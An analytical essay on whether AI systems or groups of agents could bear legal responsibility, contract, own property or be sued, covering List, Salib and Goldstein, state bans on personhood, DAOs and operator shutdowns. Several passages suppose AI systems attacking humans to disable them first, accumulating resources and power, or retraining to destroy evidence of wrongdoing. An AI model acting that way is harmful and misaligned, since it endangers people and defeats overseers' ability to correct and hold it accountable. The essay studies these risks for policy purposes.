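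List considers such responsibility because human responsibility sometimes seems too small for the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people died. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. A similar gap between harm and human responsibility could arise if an AI system did serious harm even though its designers, owners and operators had all been careful. List does not infer from such a gap that the system must be responsible; a hurricane can also leave one without being responsible for the harm.

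List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance or war only if the system is fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Either arrangement might need money or insurance behind it to compensate victims. Where a system cannot be a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which its owner or operator pays for harm even if not at fault.

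Meeting the moral condition would be difficult. Designers could write moral constraints into a system, which would make its behaviour easier to check, but nobody knows how to state morality completely. They could instead train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes its behaviour harder to verify. List also reports a reviewer's suggestion that the law might not need to require moral agency. In negligence cases, courts ask whether conduct met an objective standard of care. A court could apply the same test to an AI system's conduct and make whoever deployed it pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

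In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that an agent's present abilities are not enough to make it morally responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility also depends on how an agent came to have its values. In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers secretly give Beth, an easy-going philosopher, the values of her hard-working colleague Ann. Beth now reasons and behaves as Ann does, but she isn't autonomous in the way Ann is, because the new values bypassed her own judgment. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in Beth's position even if it has every ability that moral agency requires, because engineers gave it its values.

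One reply is that people don't choose their upbringing either. List points out that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that a child gradually becomes able to question what its parents taught it, whereas a designer may fix a robot's values before it can question anything. Their objection is therefore strongest against agents that cannot revise their goals, and weaker against agents that have revised them over time for their own reasons. The objection also doesn't affect List's alternative, because a human representative can accept liability whether or not the machine is autonomous.

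### The case for letting AI systems contract and be sued

The law could give artificial agents some legal powers without first deciding whether they are morally responsible. Laukyte (2017) argues in *Artificial agents among us* that if an artificial agent meets the conditions on which we grant rights to groups such as companies, it should have similar rights, suited to what it can do. These rights would come with duties, so an agent with the right to make a contract would also have a duty to perform it.

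Laukyte argues from consistency, but the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue from human self-interest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that if future AI systems can carry out long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours, people and those systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other first. To remedy this, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm, as companies can.

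The payoffs here are those of the disk-space example, with "attack" in place of "defect", except that trade adds 2 for each side as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth 4 to each side, more than the 3 from attacking alone, so neither side gains by breaking it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides trust each other to keep it, but doesn't guarantee that trust.

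Contracts matter to the argument because much trade takes time. If a laboratory promises an AI system a reward for a year's honest work and then keeps the work without paying, the system currently has no legal remedy. A right to sue would bind the laboratory to its promise. The laboratory would need the same protection, so the system would also have to be open to lawsuits and own something it could lose.

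Critics worry about what AI systems would do with the property. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes no firm position on personhood, notes that legal rights could let AI systems accumulate resources and concentrate power. In the example, trade worth 2 would no longer keep the peace if wealth raised the value of a successful attack from 3 to more than 4. Trade also keeps the peace only if the system wants what it can buy and believes that nobody will confiscate its earnings or delete it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has limits. It seems most useful while each side still needs the other, which may not last.

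A more immediate worry is that companies could use AI personhood to avoid liability. A company might give a risky system its own legal identity and very little money, then tell victims to sue the system. Letting people sue AI systems is therefore safe only if those who profit from the systems also remain liable, or if the systems have enough money or insurance to pay.

### Laws that rule out personhood

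Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that the Idaho and Utah statutes stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts Tennessee as the fourth state with such a law. A list from June 2026 still showed Tennessee's bill as pending, but JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the legislature had passed it.

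More states may follow. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

Supporters of a ban on AI personhood have religious reasons, and they worry about children who use chatbots and about accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told Kiowa County Press in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that it would stop companies from shifting blame onto AI, for example when a self-driving car crashes. This is a reasonable aim, and a ban does block one way for companies to avoid liability. But it doesn't determine whether the carmaker, the software company or the owner should pay. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that existing law can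 already hold several parties responsible.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws for closing the question permanently. This overstates their legal force, since a later legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute. The practical concern is stronger, because perhaps none of the laws would prompt anyone to reconsider the question when the evidence changes.

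In the states that ban AI personhood, only people or companies can provide the responsibility List demands. Groups of artificial agents might still act through a legal form that someone else created. Utah, for example, recognises DAOs but refuses to recognise AI systems. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, adopt rules that make it follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The company would be the legal person, so a ban on AI personhood might not apply. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, and a court might disregard the arrangement.

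An unregistered group would be harder to classify. The Ooki ruling relied on a definition that requires "two or more persons", and nobody disputed that the token holders were persons. If AI systems held all the tokens, a court would have to decide whether their owners were the real members or whether there was no association to sue.

### Who owes the debt when the members change

Suppose a group of ten agents has legal standing and owes a customer $1 million. If each agent owed a tenth, the customer would have to decide what happens to the share of an agent that someone has copied, retrained or deleted. It is simpler for the group to owe the whole sum and pay it from a common fund, whoever its members are.

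This doesn't stop the members from leaving the debt behind. An operator could copy all ten agents into a new group, move the customers to it and abandon the old group with an empty account. Courts face this problem with companies, and sometimes make a new company pay if it is merely the old one under another name. They usually check whether the two have the same owners, managers or business. With artificial agents, they might also have to ask how similar two models are, and no court has settled how much retraining makes a model a different one.

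Some duties must bind every copy of an agent. If an agent learns a customer's trade secret and promises to keep it, a copy of that agent knows the secret too. The promise protects the customer only if it binds all the copies, including any that join other groups. Deleting the agent that made the promise wouldn't protect the secret if one copy survived. A duty to deliver goods is different because the customer doesn't care which agent performs it, so the group could replace a member without breaking its promise.

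A group of agents that has caused harm may need to retrain its members to prevent further harm, as a company might change its safety procedures. But retraining could also destroy evidence of why the agents acted as they did, and so help the group escape responsibility. List endorses an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal states, like a flight recorder. If that record were kept outside the agents, a court could still investigate the old behaviour after retraining had removed it.

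Creditors can claim against the estate of a person who dies in debt, but they have nothing to claim when an operator switches off an agent that owns nothing. A common fund helps, provided that the law gives the group's creditors first claim on it.

### When there is too little to seize

Even a fund that nobody can raid may be too small to deter the group from a harmful plan. For example, the ten agents might have $1 million and be considering a plan that would earn an extra $300,000 but has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so the plan is bad overall. But the group can lose no more than the $1.3 million it would then have, so its expected loss is only $65,000, and it will go ahead if it cares only about its own money.

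Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the full damage and knew about the plan would charge at least $500,000, so the plan would no longer be worth carrying out. But the insurer would need to know what the agents intended, and their behaviour might change after the next update. Making the operator liable for whatever the fund cannot cover would have a similar effect, and the operator can see what the agents are doing more easily than an insurer can.

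A court may want to stop the group as well as make it pay, but that can be difficult when the software runs on a blockchain, as Ooki DAO shows. The order in that case also covered the companies that provided web hosting or registered the organisation's domain name, which could take down the website. Agents that communicate only with other programs may not need a website, so a court might have to direct its order at whoever supplies their computing power.

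### Operators who can override the group

An operator that can stop the agents, change their instructions or empty their fund can also make the group break its promises. If the ten agents have agreed to deliver medicine to a hospital and the operator diverts them to a better-paying customer, the hospital has a valid complaint. Under List's analysis, people share responsibility for a system's actions when they knowingly operate, authorise or design it. Here the operator made the decision itself, so it should compensate the hospital even if the contract names only the group.

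The operator could try to avoid this by giving up control, as bZeroX's founders claimed to do when they handed over the keys. That would make the group's promises more reliable, but nobody could then stop the agents if they became dangerous. The DAO's members were in a similar position until the rest of Ethereum intervened with a fork, but agents that act in the physical world may do harm that a fork can't reverse.

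If the operator keeps its control, the law must not discourage it from using that control for safety. Suppose the operator halts the agents because one of them is about to release a dangerous product, and the halt delays the hospital's medicine. An operator that must pay for every broken contract may wait too long. The group's insurance could cover losses from shutdowns ordered for safety, while the operator paid for those it ordered for profit. Someone independent would have to decide whether each shutdown was for safety or profit, and would need access to both the operator's and the agents' records.
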